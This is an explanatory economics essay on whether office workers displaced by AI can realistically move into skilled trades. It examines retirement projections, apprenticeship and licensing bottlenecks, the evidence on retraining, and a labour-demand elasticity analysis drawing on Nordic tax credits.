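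The claim that 41% will retire is usually credited to the training body NCCER and dates from the early 2020s. The median age of construction workers is about 42, so roughly 41% of them would have been over 46 in 2021. For the claim to be true, nearly all of that group would have to retire by 2031, many in their fifties. Some tradespeople do retire early because of knee or back problems, but so many early retirements would be extraordinary. A more realistic estimate is that most of those who were 55 or older in 2021 will retire within the decade, which is about a fifth of the workforce, or 2% a year. This is close to the rough estimate for electricians above, that 21,000 people, or about 2.5% of the trade, leave the labour force each year.

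The 41% figure would be more believable if it counted people who leave for any reason. If 7.6% of electricians leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, 55% of today's electricians will have left in ten years (1 − 0.924¹⁰ = 0.55). The true share is probably lower, because newcomers drop out more often than people with 20 years in a trade. Most of those who left would be going to other jobs.

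An older workforce doesn't necessarily mean more openings either. BLS notes that older workers are more likely to leave the labour force but less likely to change occupation, so occupations with an older workforce don't consistently lose the largest share of their workers. Its latest projections don't show departures speeding up. O*NET OnLine's *Maine Employment Trends* gives the previous national projection for electricians, 81,000 openings a year from 2024 to 2034, of which about 73,300 would come from people leaving. The new figure for leavers is 11% lower. For plumbers, the 2024–34 edition of BLS's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* projected 44,000 openings a year. BLS has since raised its growth forecast by half but cut openings to 42,000, because it now expects fewer people to leave. BLS warns against treating these numbers as precise targets, so a change of this size between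 editions may mean little, but it is hard to reconcile with a sudden wave of retirements.

### From 8.5 million tradespeople to 7.1 million

The trades' past size is a better argument that they have room for more workers. *Construction Workforce Shifts*, an analysis of census data by the home builders' association NAHB, found that American construction had 8.5 million trade workers in 2006 and 7.1 million in 2024. NAHB thinks this loss helps explain the shortages its members report. Construction once employed 1.4 million more tradespeople, so perhaps it could do so again.

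The first part of the fall was clearly due to a lack of work rather than tradespeople's unwillingness to do it. The peak came at the height of a housing bubble, when builders started about 1.8 million homes in a year. After the crash, construction shed more than 2 million jobs, and its unemployment rate reached 27% in early 2010. NAHB's count includes people looking for construction work as well as those who have it, so layoffs alone didn't reduce it. The count fell when people gave up on the industry or when new workers stopped joining.

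Demand has since recovered only partly. Builders started about 1.4 million homes in 2024, 24% fewer than in 2006, while the number of tradespeople was down by 16%. The comparison is rough because housing is only part of construction, but it doesn't suggest that the workforce has shrunk more than the work. Construction also had only 259,000 vacancies in October 2026, less than a fifth of the 1.4 million workers supposedly missing. Some people who left after 2008 never came back, and contractors probably did feel their absence when building picked up, but most of the jobs they left no longer exist.

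Electricians seem to have avoided the decline. FRED's *Employed full time* counts 778,000 full-time employed electricians in 2006, and a different official survey found 757,000 employed electricians in 2025, so the trade is about as big as it was at the peak. The trade can also grow quickly in a boom. The number of full-time electricians rose by 110,000, or 16%, between 2004 and 2006, but had fallen by 50,000 by 2008. Survey error may exaggerate both changes, but someone who entered the trade in 2006 could easily have been out of work before finishing an apprenticeship.

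The construction industry as a whole did add jobs, but many were in offices. Its total labour force of 12.1 million is slightly above the old peak, while the share who work in the trades has fallen from 71% in 2005 to less than 59%. The number of managers grew from 1.2 million to 2 million. NAHB suggests that bigger firms, stricter building codes and design software created demand for office staff. For a displaced project analyst, a job in a contractor's office might once have been an easier move than an apprenticeship, but AI can increasingly do that kind of work too.

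### Immigration and the usual intake

Immigrants are a large part of the usual intake, so immigration policy can change how many places are left for other people. Baker reports in *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth* that immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs the American economy added between 2014 and 2024. They matter even more in construction, where roughly a third of tradespeople were born abroad. That share is higher among roofers, plasterers and drywall installers, and lower among electricians and plumbers, whose licences are harder for new arrivals to get.

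If immigrants normally take a quarter of the 587,000 yearly openings in construction and extraction, and stricter policy halves their number, employers would need other workers for about 73,000 places a year. On paper, that is enough for the 65,000 office workers a year in the ten-year scenario where a quarter of those displaced turn to the trades.

Few displaced knowledge workers would want most of these openings. Construction labourers and helpers alone account for 137,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the total. Their median pay is $46,680, and BLS reports that construction labourers have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation. A displaced clerk could start within weeks because the work takes little training, but people who recommend a trade don't have this work in mind.

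Contractors may also respond to missing workers by building less. *How Do Labor Shortages Affect Residential Construction and Housing Affordability?* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2024) compares American counties before and after a federal programme stepped up deportations. Counties lost construction workers and built fewer homes, and American-born construction workers lost work as well. A likely reason is that the trades depend on one another, since an electrician can't wire a house until someone has framed it. If the same happens now, having fewer immigrants will reduce both the number of jobs for electricians and plumbers and the competition for those jobs.

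BLS's method builds in a similar link, because it assumes that everyone who wants work in 2035 will have it, apart from people briefly between jobs. A smaller labour force therefore leads directly to fewer projected jobs. BLS expects the economy to add 5.9 million jobs by 2035, growth of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. According to Axios, other reports attribute part of the slower job growth to the huge drop in immigration over the past year or so. If the government reversed its immigration policy, any extra places could also disappear before a new apprentice qualified.

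### Fewer trainers, and a wave that ends

A wave of retirements in a trade opens many jobs at once but leaves fewer experienced workers to train the people who could fill them. Newly hired heating and cooling technicians usually work beside experienced ones, and qualified plumbers direct apprentices on site. Suppose a firm has ten experienced plumbers who can each supervise one apprentice. If three retire in the same year, the firm has three more jobs to fill but can train only seven apprentices instead of ten.

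When a worker retires, someone already in the firm usually moves up, and the job left for an outsider is at the bottom. The highest-paid tenth of electricians earn more than $108,510 a year and the lowest-paid tenth less than $42,640, so a newcomer hired after a well-paid master electrician retires may earn less than half what the retiree did.

The extra retirements will also stop, because they come from the baby boomers, the large generation born between 1946 and 1964. Baker points out that the youngest of them will turn 70 in 2034, when very few will still be working. An office worker who starts an apprenticeship in January 2027 will qualify when the youngest boomers are 67 or 68 and most of the generation has retired.

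The hypothetical town shows how few extra places a large older generation could open. Its 100 plumbers each work for 40 years. If their ages are evenly spread, 25 of them are in the last ten years of their careers, and 2.5 retire each year. Suppose that a large older generation raises the 25 to 35. Then 3.5 retire each year, which opens ten more places over the decade for the town's 30 former office workers. Over the following 30 years, the other 65 plumbers retire at only about 2.2 a year, while most of the newcomers who replaced the older generation are still too young to retire. If the town had expanded its training to produce 3.5 plumbers a year, it would then be training over 50% more than it needed to replace those retiring.

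## Who can enter a trade and how long it takes

An office worker can't immediately replace a retiring electrician, because most American states require a licence for unsupervised electrical work, and the licence requires years of experience. People usually get that experience by working for a contractor who already employs qualified electricians.

### From an office to an electrician's licence

A 45-year-old payroll manager in northern Virginia who loses her $90,000-a-year job in December 2026 could apply for an electrician's apprenticeship. The electricians' union there, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), trains apprentices jointly with local contractors. According to Local 26 JATC's *Inside Wireman ‘A’ Apprentice*, she would pay $50, have her college send a transcript and then take an aptitude test. The deadline for the 2026 class was 31 March. If the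 2027 class follows the same calendar, she would apply by the end of March 2027 and start that autumn.

If she gets in, she signs an agreement and goes to work for one of the union's contractors, as Local 26 JATC's *What is the Joint Apprenticeship and Training Committee?* explains. The training lasts five years. Local 26 JATC's *Inside Wireman ‘A’ Apprenticeship Program* specifies at least 8,000 hours of work supervised by a journeyman (a fully qualified electrician) and 800 hours in class. She would attend school one day every two weeks for the first four years and one evening a week in the fifth. The committee would move her to a new contractor every year so she learned different kinds of work.

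Virginia then requires an exam. Under rules published by Virginia's Legislative Information System, candidates can take it after four years of experience and 240 hours of vocational training, or after two years if they have a two-year qualification in a related field. Someone with an engineering degree related to the trade needs only one year, which helps a displaced electrical engineer but not an accountant. The exam is a small obstacle. It has 70 open-book questions, a pass mark of 70% and fees of $250, according to Housecall Pro's *Electrical Licensing*, a guide from a company that sells software to trade businesses. The payroll manager would get her licence in late 2032, aged 50 or 51.

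Local 26 pays apprentices a rising share of the journeyman rate, which was $59.50 an hour in June 2025. The table assumes that each year an apprentice works 2,000 paid hours and passes one year of school.

| Year | Share of journeyman rate | Hourly pay | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45%, then 47% | $26.78, then $27.97 | $54,750 |
| 2 | 50% | $29.75 | $59,500 |
| 3 | 60% | $35.70 | $71,400 |
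| 4 | 70% | $41.65 | $83,300 |
| 5 | 80% | $47.60 | $95,200 |
| Qualified | 100% | $59.50 | $119,000 |

She would earn about $364,000 over the five years, compared with $450,000 in her old job. Once qualified, she would earn $29,000 a year more than she used to, which would put her comfortably in the best-paid tenth of American electricians. The median electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024. An apprentice on the same percentages of that median would earn about $28,500 in the first year and $190,000 over all five.

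### Trades with low barriers

House painting is much easier to enter. In most states, someone who paints for an employer needs no licence, and a contractor who is short of staff could put the payroll manager to work within days. The main federal rule requires firms working on homes built before 1978, which may contain lead paint, to have at least one worker certified to handle it. The certification course takes a day.

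Labouring on a building site is just as open. Median pay for construction labourers and helpers is $46,680, and painters earn only slightly more, so she would lose nearly half her old salary. She would still earn more than a typical apprentice electrician until about the fifth year. But everyone else can also enter these jobs in a week, so a large inflow would push pay down quickly.

### Why interest alone creates no training places

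A college can take more applicants by adding a class, but an apprenticeship also needs an employer with enough work for the apprentice and a qualified person to supervise. Employers and unions sponsor the programmes, invest significantly in each one and set the minimum qualifications for apprentices, according to the Alaska Workforce Investment Board's *2026 Alaska Apprenticeships Report*. In Washington State, most programmes accept people only when they can guarantee them a job afterwards, according to KUOW's *As AI threatens white-collar jobs, Washington trade schools are booming*. AEJATC, a joint electrical training committee, tells applicants that completing an application doesn't guarantee a job with a contractor, but that they can ask to join a waiting list for work.

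The second limit is supervision, because many states restrict the number of apprentices per qualified electrician, often to one. At that ratio, a firm with ten qualified electricians can start only two apprentices a year, since each stays for five years. Contractors may also train fewer people than the industry needs, because a rival can hire an apprentice away as soon as the training ends. Joint committees such as Local 26's ease this problem by sharing the cost of training among many firms.

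Training places rise and fall with building work. In New Zealand, 24% fewer people started apprenticeships in 2025 than in 2024, and the total number of apprentices fell 14% to 59,720, according to Education Ministry figures in News Wire's *Apprentice numbers fall to a 15 year low* (2026). The fall continued into early 2026, just as building began to recover. In south-western Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' union that recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed has now assembled a class of more than 200 and wants more because data centres need electricity, a May article in Fortune (2026) reported.

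Governments can fund classroom training during a slump, but they can't easily ensure that contractors have work. If displaced office workers also spent less on home improvements, contractors would have fewer training places to offer just as more people applied for them.

### Applicants, apprentices and people who finish

Some electrical apprenticeship programmes already turn away nearly all applicants. LaborPress' *IBEW Local 25’s apprenticeship drives interest in electrical trades on Long Island* reports that 884 people applied to join one class and almost 500 passed the aptitude test. The union planned to admit 45 to 50, or about one in every 18 to 20 applicants. WNY Labor Today's *In Michigan, Electrical Apprenticeship ‘Demand Grows As Industry Expands’* (2026) reports that a programme in Ann Arbor receives up to 1,200 applications a year for 30 to 60 places and can't grow because it lacks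 training capacity. The programme for the Puget Sound area around Seattle expected 2,700 to 2,800 applications in what its training director thought would be a record year.

These ratios exaggerate how many people miss out. If 1,000 people each apply to the same three programmes with 100 places each, every programme reports ten applications per place, although there are only 3.3 people per place. Journalists are also more likely to write about programmes with queues, and union apprenticeships are the most attractive. The IBEW and its contractors take in about 19,500 apprentices a year, roughly a quarter of the 72,700 yearly openings officially projected for electricians. Most other entrants go through non-union firms, which may be less selective and often pay less.

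Still, long queues for apprenticeships suggest that young people do want trade jobs. They seemed less interested a few years ago. On the recruiting site Handshake, the rate at which young people applied for technical jobs such as plumbing and electrical work fell 49% between 2020 and 2022, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Interest has since recovered. Enrolment in trade-focused two-year college programmes has risen by almost 20% since 2020, according to Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025).

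The number of construction apprentices has also risen since 2020, by more than 60% in non-union programmes and roughly 20% in union ones, according to Labor Department data that Independent Electrical Contractors uses to promote the non-union route. The number finishing each year rose by 48% in non-union programmes and 22% in union ones, though completions lag enrolment by several years. In October, Associated Builders and Contractors of Wisconsin's *Construction apprenticeship program celebrates record enrollment* (2026) reported almost 2,800 apprentices, more than 700 of them in their first year.

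Many apprentices never qualify. The US Department of Labor has put the completion rate for registered apprenticeships below 35%, though these cover many occupations besides the trades. Some apprentices leave because the skills they have learned get them a better job, but others run out of money, lose their place when there is too little work, or find that they dislike the job.

Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, shows how fast a local workforce can grow under favourable conditions. The electricians' union there grew from 7,500 to 12,000 trained electricians in a decade, or almost 5% a year, and says it kept up with demand (Data Center Frontier's *In Defense of Data Centers*). The union sponsored the article and has an interest in assuring developers that it can staff their projects. But growth that large suggests that steady work attracted plenty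 of recruits.

An office worker also has to compete with people who have a head start. In Mount Vernon, Ohio, high-school students who complete a pre-apprenticeship course enter the local union's programme without the aptitude test or interview that other applicants face, Knox Pages reports. In western New York, applicants to one union apprenticeship need some hands-on experience and some electrical schooling, according to the public broadcaster BTPM (2026). The payroll manager might have to spend a year as a helper before she could apply.

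### What technology companies are paying for

Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026) reports that companies building data centres have begun to pay for training because they increasingly fear that a worker shortage could hold back AI expansion. Meta is spending $115 million on the first year of a scheme that will initially enrol about 5,000 people, or about $23,000 each, according to Quartz (July 2026). The scheme also covers transport and housing. Graduates of the five-week training get a job offer from a contractor on a Meta project, according to Equipment World's *Want to Build Data Centers?*

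This removes two of the payroll manager's main problems, since somebody else pays for the course and graduates are guaranteed a job. But five weeks is about 200 hours of training, far too little for a licence. Graduates would start as helpers or trainees, and the guarantee covers only their first job.

Google's scheme deals more directly with the shortage of places. Google is giving $50 million to the IBEW and its contractors, who aim to raise their yearly intake from 19,500 to 30,000 over three years. It also funds a group that moves people from preparatory courses into registered construction apprenticeships, according to Google's *Growing the next generation of American workers*. The intake target is ambitious, given that union electrical programmes grew by about 2% in 2025. They added about 1,500 apprentices, and Construction Owners puts their total at more than 70,000.

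If the unions and contractors reach the target, they will take in 10,500 more people a year. Suppose AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers over a decade and a tenth of them headed for the three best-known trades. Then 12,000 a year would try to become electricians, which is close to the number of extra places. But they would compete for those places with people the programmes already reject, including more than 800 a year on Long Island.

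The money could also arrive too late for the building boom that prompted it. The think tank CSIS estimates that AI data centres will require another 140,000 tradespeople by 2030, and that apprenticeships must expand by half and will need more instructors (*Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*). Another July article in Quartz (2026) warned that people who began electrical apprenticeships in 2024 or 2025 will qualify between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest, and that some may finish after the boom has ended. Someone who starts in 2027 would not qualify until 2032. These apprentices would help to build data centres while they learned, but they would bear most of the risk that construction slows.

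### How many people say they would move, and how many can

Surveys suggest that many people are willing to enter a trade. The job site FlexJobs found that 62% of white-collar workers would leave the office for a trade if it meant better stability and pay, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). About a quarter of Generation Z are seriously considering or pursuing a trade, according to the plumbing supplier SupplyHouse. But the FlexJobs question assumes better stability and pay, which are in doubt, and respondents could say yes without committing to anything. If 62% of all 52.1 million knowledge workers were willing and 1% of those applied to the IBEW in the same year, there would be 323,000 applicants, or about 17 for each place.

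There is little good data on how many graduates actually move into the trades. Yoder reports that 73% of American adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, but the survey measures worry rather than moves. *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) describes apprenticeships that are attracting graduates, and KUOW met several graduates at an electricians' school north of Seattle. One had an English degree that had not led to a stable career. Another had left college just before the 2008 recession, a reminder that graduates retrained as electricians before generative AI existed. These accounts show that the move is possible, but they can't show how common it is.

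In a model by Ramírez and colleagues, about 11 million Americans need a new occupation by 2035. The researchers judged each possible move by demand for the new job, overlap in skills, pay and the time needed to get any legally required credentials. Only about one in seven of these workers had a direct path into growing work, with little or no retraining and no loss of income. Almost half might face large skill gaps, lower wages or the need for extra credentials.

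About 85% of the growing jobs require credentials of some kind. Ramírez and colleagues distinguish credentials that the law requires from those that employers prefer and can drop. Electrical work often involves both kinds. Their estimate covers all growing occupations and describes feasible moves rather than likely ones. A well-paid professional's move into a trade would often fail their test for a direct path on pay alone.

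### What displaced workers lose, and whether retraining helps

A displaced worker can't keep the old salary by refusing to retrain, so a trade should be compared with the next best job available. Research on earlier layoffs gives some idea of what that job pays. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed Pennsylvania workers who had been with their employers for at least six years and lost their jobs when firms shrank in the early 1980s. About five years later, they still earned roughly 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the long run if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

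Suppose the payroll manager faces a 25% pay cut. Her next best office job pays $67,500 a year, or $337,500 over five years. The Local 26 apprenticeship pays about $364,000 over the same period, so she would be better off even before she qualifies. A typical American apprenticeship would pay her about $190,000, some $147,000 less than the office job, and she would still earn less than in the office job after qualifying. Whether retraining leaves her better off depends mainly on which apprenticeship she can get, and the best-paid programmes are likely to have the longest queues. If AI pushed office pay down much further, even an ordinary apprenticeship could become the better choice.

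Trials of retraining have given mixed results. From 2011 to 2013, researchers working for the US Department of Labor randomly assigned more than 30,000 job-seekers at 28 local agencies to receive basic services only, basic services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. After 30 months, one-to-one help had raised earnings, but adding access to training money had no detectable benefit. Many people without that access found training elsewhere, which weakened the comparison, and 30 months is too short to judge a five-year apprenticeship.

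Benjamin Hyman (2018) followed workers for longer. He studied a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, and compared workers whose cases went to lenient officials with those assigned to strict ones. Chance largely decided which official handled a case, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. Workers who got retraining and support earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Hyman's explanation is that their new skills lost value over time, which would be a concern in a trade where robots are becoming able to do the work.

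Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of several and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the best cases. The programmes chose applicants carefully, worked closely with employers and gave people practical support. Apprenticeships share the first two features. But the participants were mostly low-paid workers, who had little salary to lose, and many trained for office or healthcare jobs. So although the trials are good evidence that links with employers matter, they are weak evidence about retraining knowledge workers for the trades.

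The gains from retraining also depend on what people study. In a separate study of displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that a year of technical, mathematical or scientific college courses raised later earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women. Other courses raised earnings very little. The researchers compared people who chose to study with people who didn't, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

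### Age, injury, location and status

Older people can certainly learn. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year of college raised the earnings of displaced workers aged 35 or older by about 8% for men and 10% for women, only slightly less than for younger people. But older workers have fewer years in which to recover the cost of training. A payroll manager who qualifies at 51 has perhaps 15 years to benefit, while a school-leaver has more than 40. She may also have a mortgage and children to support while earning an apprentice's wage. Contractors, too, weigh the cost of training against the years a trainee is likely to work when they choose whom to train.

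The work is also harder on the body than office work. In 2023, American construction had 9.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 across all industries. Less serious damage is far more common, particularly to knees, backs and shoulders. A 45-year-old office worker entering a trade has less wear from kneeling and lifting than someone who has done the work for twenty years, but she lacks the strength and habits that experienced tradespeople have built up. An injury in her second year could end her training before she gets a licence, after she has already left her office career.

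She could perhaps do her old job from home, but in a trade she would have to live near building sites and a training centre. Her licence would also not be valid everywhere. Virginia has reciprocal arrangements with Alabama, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio and West Virginia, according to Housecall Pro, so moving to a data-centre project in Texas would mean more paperwork and possibly another exam.

Loss of status may deter some people who could afford the pay cut. A coordinator of a pre-apprenticeship programme in Seattle told KUOW that more middle-class students were joining, and that their white-collar parents asked whether a trade was a smart choice for a child who could succeed at university. The stigma seems to be fading, but a lawyer who becomes a helper at 45 still takes orders from people half that age. Women face a further difficulty because they hold only about 3% of electricians' jobs.

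### Whether AI could shorten the training

Autor and Thompson suggest that AI could open previously exclusive occupations, including the skilled trades, to more people. They distinguish expert tasks, which take long training, from tasks that most workers can already do. If technology takes over an occupation's expert tasks, more people qualify for what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. Over roughly four decades, inventory clerks' employment rose 175% and their wages fell 13%, as software and scanners took over the difficult tracking and pricing. Accounting clerks kept their difficult work while software took over their filing and arithmetic, and their employment fell 32% while their wages rose 39%.

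AI could either lower or raise the skill that the trades require. An AI assistant that identified an old fuse box through a camera and talked a novice through replacing it would take over expert work, so electricians, like inventory clerks, would need less expertise. Software that answers calls and writes invoices has the opposite effect, because it leaves plumbers more of the day for difficult repairs. Since AI can so far do only the paperwork, the trades are closer to the accounting clerks, in that each firm needs fewer people and those people need more skill.

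The best evidence that AI helps novices comes from offices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The gain was roughly twice as large for the least experienced agents, while the most experienced gained little. Autor and Thompson read this as evidence that AI speeds up learning. But a novice electrician has to carry out the advice by hand rather than type an answer, and a wrong suggestion could electrocute someone.

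No published trial seems to compare apprentice electricians or plumbers with and without an AI assistant. Construction Owners reports that union training centres plan to use virtual and augmented reality, and that Google will offer its introductory AI course to electrical apprentices, but these plans don't show whether the training improves apprentices' skills. In the most useful trial, experienced inspectors would check both groups' work without knowing which apprentices had used AI.

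Even a very good AI assistant would not by itself shorten an apprenticeship, because the law requires a minimum number of hours. If AI guidance taught the payroll manager in two years what now takes four, Virginia would still make her wait four years to take the exam. Contractors could use the technology sooner by having each qualified electrician oversee more novices, but limits on the number of apprentices per electrician would prevent many from doing so. For AI to speed up entry to a licensed trade, states would have to base licenses on what people can do instead of how long they have worked.

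### Why easier entry and protected pay conflict

Licensing exists partly for safety, since a bad electrical connection can start a fire that harms neighbours as well as the customer. But besides excluding incompetent people, the rules keep out competent ones who can't spare four years to qualify. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared counties on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and the other did not. They found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Licensed workers tend to earn more than similar unlicensed ones, though part of the difference may reflect greater skill.

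People already in a trade therefore have a financial reason to oppose faster routes into it, even safe ones. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist if AI lets nurses do more of doctors' work. Electricians who spent five years on apprentice pay could reasonably resist letting newcomers qualify after two.

Long training slows a fall in pay but does not by itself prevent it. In the hypothetical town, 30 extra plumbers cut the hourly wage from $40 to $30. If training rules let in only six of them a year, the wage falls by $2 a year and still reaches $30 after five years. The delay allows time for retirements or new demand to soften the fall, but only a permanent limit on the number of workers keeps pay up.

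A lasting limit on entry to one trade also affects others. Former office workers who can't become plumbers still need an income, and some will try painting or labouring, which don't require a licence. Immigrants to Norway similarly moved mainly into building trades without licensing rules. Pay for painters and labourers then falls further than it would have if plumbing had been open. Licensed plumbers would keep most of their pay, partly at the expense of painters, who earned less to begin with.

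## How much more trade work people buy when it gets cheaper

If newcomers push down pay in a trade, contractors can charge less, and customers may then order more work. In the hypothetical town, lower prices created 15 extra plumbing jobs, one for every two newcomers, but only because the example assumed customers would respond that strongly. In practice, how much more customers buy depends on the type of work, such as a pipe repair or a kitchen remodel.

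### Five kinds of trade work

**Emergency repair.** A lower price brings in only a few extra orders, from people who would otherwise have put up with a cold radiator or a dripping valve. Households call a plumber because a pipe has burst, not because plumbers are cheap, and they will pay almost any price. Demand for this work is much more like demand for the complaint letters that Hinton's niece answers than like demand for healthcare.

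Owners can put off routine maintenance such as servicing a boiler, clearing gutters or repainting window frames, so a lower price should persuade some of them to do it more often. But owners have little reason to service a boiler every month, and the law sets the frequency of some work. British landlords, for example, must have gas appliances checked every year, whatever the price. Better maintenance also prevents some breakdowns, so the trade would later lose some repair work, offsetting part of the gain.

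Many homeowners have put off renovations they want but don't need, such as a new kitchen, and a lower price can persuade some of them to order the work. Some of these orders would have come later anyway. An owner who moves a new bathroom up from 2029 to 2027 won't order another in 2029, so orders may jump when prices fall and then drop back part of the way. Owners also have to pay for tiles and cabinets and live without a kitchen for a month, and lower wages for carpenters don't change either.

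**New building.** Site wages are a fairly small part of the price of a house. If a new house sells for $400,000 and its builder spent $80,000 on site wages, a 25% wage cut saves $20,000, or 5% of the price. Where builders compete for scarce plots, landowners can charge more for land and keep part of that saving. If a city allows only 500 new homes a year, lower wages won't raise that limit, and a builder who is waiting six months for a transformer can't finish sooner by hiring cheaper electricians.

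The amount of new building can still depend heavily on its total cost. In Sweden, interest rates and building costs rose sharply together, and developers of rental flats struggled to make projects profitable. Housing investment fell in 2024 to its lowest level since 2013, according to the construction industry body Byggföretagen (2025). Higher interest rates also drove away many buyers, so the slump doesn't show how much wages alone would affect building.

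**Industrial work.** An owner who loses $10,000 for every hour a factory's production line is stopped will hardly care whether the electrician earns $40 or $60 an hour. If labour were cheaper, the owner might have machines inspected more often or keep an old one running. Electricians' pay has little influence on whether a company builds a data centre, because the chips and other equipment cost far more than the electricians' labour.

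### Jobs people do themselves

Householders can also do some work themselves, which makes demand for simple jobs more sensitive to price. Nordic governments have tried to turn this unpaid work into paid work. Sweden lets people deduct part of the labour cost of repairs and renovation from their income tax, partly so that they will hire someone and spend the time saved at their own jobs, according to the finance ministry's memorandum *Tillfälligt höjd subventionsgrad för rotavdraget* (2025).

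The Swedish government told parliament that the National Audit Office had found the deduction had a very limited effect on how much its users worked and earned. The deduction did contribute a fair amount to reducing demand for undeclared trade work. When a customer stops paying a carpenter in cash and asks for an invoice, recorded sales rise but carpenters have no more work than before.

AI guidance could move some jobs the other way, from tradespeople to householders. Suppose a plumber charges $150 to replace a kitchen tap, not counting the tap. A householder who would need five hours and values her time at $40 an hour would give up $200 worth of time, so she calls the plumber. If an AI assistant looks at the fittings through her phone and cuts the job to two hours, she gives up only $80 worth by doing it herself. Even if the plumber's wage fell by 25%, his charge would fall no lower than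 $112.50, so she would still do the job herself. Someone who has lost an office job may value an hour at much less than $40, and would then do the work herself even without AI.

The effect should be largest for painting, assembling and replacing simple parts, while rules limit it for much of the other work. Harju, Jysmä and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Household Tax Credit Increase Demand and Employment in the Service Sector?* that Finnish housing companies, which own blocks of flats, require a qualified person for plumbing and electrical work. They also doubt that most taxpayers have the professional knowledge that many renovation jobs need. AI can supply some of that knowledge, but not a licence or the feel for how far to tighten a fitting.

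### From customers' orders to tradespeople's jobs

A fall in wages lowers the customer's bill by a smaller percentage, because the bill also covers materials, vans, insurance and the contractor's profit. The size of the saving depends on labour's share of the bill, which varies between jobs. In a survey question, Harju and colleagues described a bathroom renovation with €1,000 of labour and €3,000 of materials. If the labour charge fell by 25%, the bill would fall from €4,000 to €3,750, or about 6%. The Swedish finance ministry gives the example of a repair with 4,000 kronor of labour and 1,000 of materials, where the same cut would save the customer 20%. A 25% cut in wages would save less in both cases, because the labour charge also includes taxes and often some of the contractor's overheads.

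Economists use the Hicks-Marshall formula to get from customers' demand for a service to employers' demand for workers:

ε_D = *s*η + (1 − *s*)σ

Here *s* is labour's share of the contractor's cost, η is the price elasticity of customers' demand and ε_D is the labour demand elasticity. The substitution elasticity, σ, measures how readily employers swap labour for machines and other inputs when their relative cost changes.

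Suppose labour is half of cost (*s* = 0.5), η is 0.5 and σ is 0.4. A 10% fall in the wage then has the following effects.

1. The contractor's cost falls by 5%, since wages are half of it, and competition forces the contractor to cut prices by 5%.
2. Customers order 2.5% more work (0.5 × 5%), which takes 2.5% more workers.
3. Labour is now cheaper compared with machines and factory-made parts, so contractors use a bit more of it on each job. That adds another 2% (0.5 × 0.4 × 10%).
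4. Altogether, contractors want 4.5% more workers, so ε_D is 0.45.

If customers were three times as responsive, with η at 1.5, ε_D would be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.95. Employers' demand for workers would still be slightly inelastic, even though customers' demand for the work was elastic, because ε_D is a weighted average of η and σ, and the low σ pulls it down. With the same weights and σ, η would have to exceed 1.6 before a 1% wage cut created more than 1% more jobs.

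The formula assumes that contractors compete hard and pass on the whole saving, and that other prices stay the same. If contractors passed on only half the saving, the first term would halve and ε_D would be about 0.33. This is a realistic possibility, because Harju and colleagues report that firms passed on only part of the cut when governments reduced value added tax (VAT) on labour-intensive services. An influx of newly qualified plumbers would probably increase competition more than a tax cut does, but perhaps not at once. If extra orders drove up the price of timber or copper, customers would also save less.

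Few researchers have estimated ε_D for particular trades, but many have for other groups of workers. Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014), in *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, collected 1,334 estimates from 151 studies, which varied widely. In an earlier version with 942 estimates, they also found that published estimates were too high on average, because striking results are more likely to be published. Their preferred estimate was about 0.25, with a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.45. Daniel Hamermesh's *Labor Demand* (1993) had put the likely range at 0.15 to 0.75, with a best guess of 0.30.

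These ranges hold output fixed, so they cover only the second term of the formula. The worked example uses 0.2 for that term, which is well inside both ranges. The ranges don't include the extra orders from customers, so most of the uncertainty about the trades lies in η.

### A test with tax credits in Sweden and Finland

A tax credit for household work can help estimate η because it makes the work cheaper for the customer without changing wages. Harju and colleagues used monthly VAT reports from Finnish and Swedish firms from 2006 to 2014 and records of who claimed the credits.

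Their best test uses a tax credit that Sweden introduced in July 2007, worth half the labour cost of home cleaning. Finland already had one and did not change it that year. The researchers compared the change in Swedish cleaning firms' sales with the change in Finnish firms' sales over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. The method is reliable only if sales in the two countries would have moved together without the new credit. They had moved together before the reform, including in their seasonal swings.

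Cleaning is almost all labour, so the credit cut its price nearly in half for anyone who claimed it. Depending on how the researchers treated extreme values and seasons, estimates of the change in Swedish firms' sales relative to Finnish firms ranged from a fall of 2.4% to a rise of 0.6%, and none was clearly different from zero. Estimates of the rise in firms' purchases of supplies ranged from 0.9% to 4.1%, and only the highest was distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the credit had no meaningful effect on how much cleaning people bought.

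A rough calculation suggests that a large rise in home cleaning would have shown up in cleaning firms' total sales, even though many of the firms work mainly in offices, which can't claim the credit. Suppose households bought a fifth of what these firms sold. If η were 1, halving the price would have doubled household purchases and raised total sales by 20%. The most favourable estimate, with its margin of error, allows a rise of at most 3.7%. That would mean 19% more home cleaning, or an η of about 0.25.

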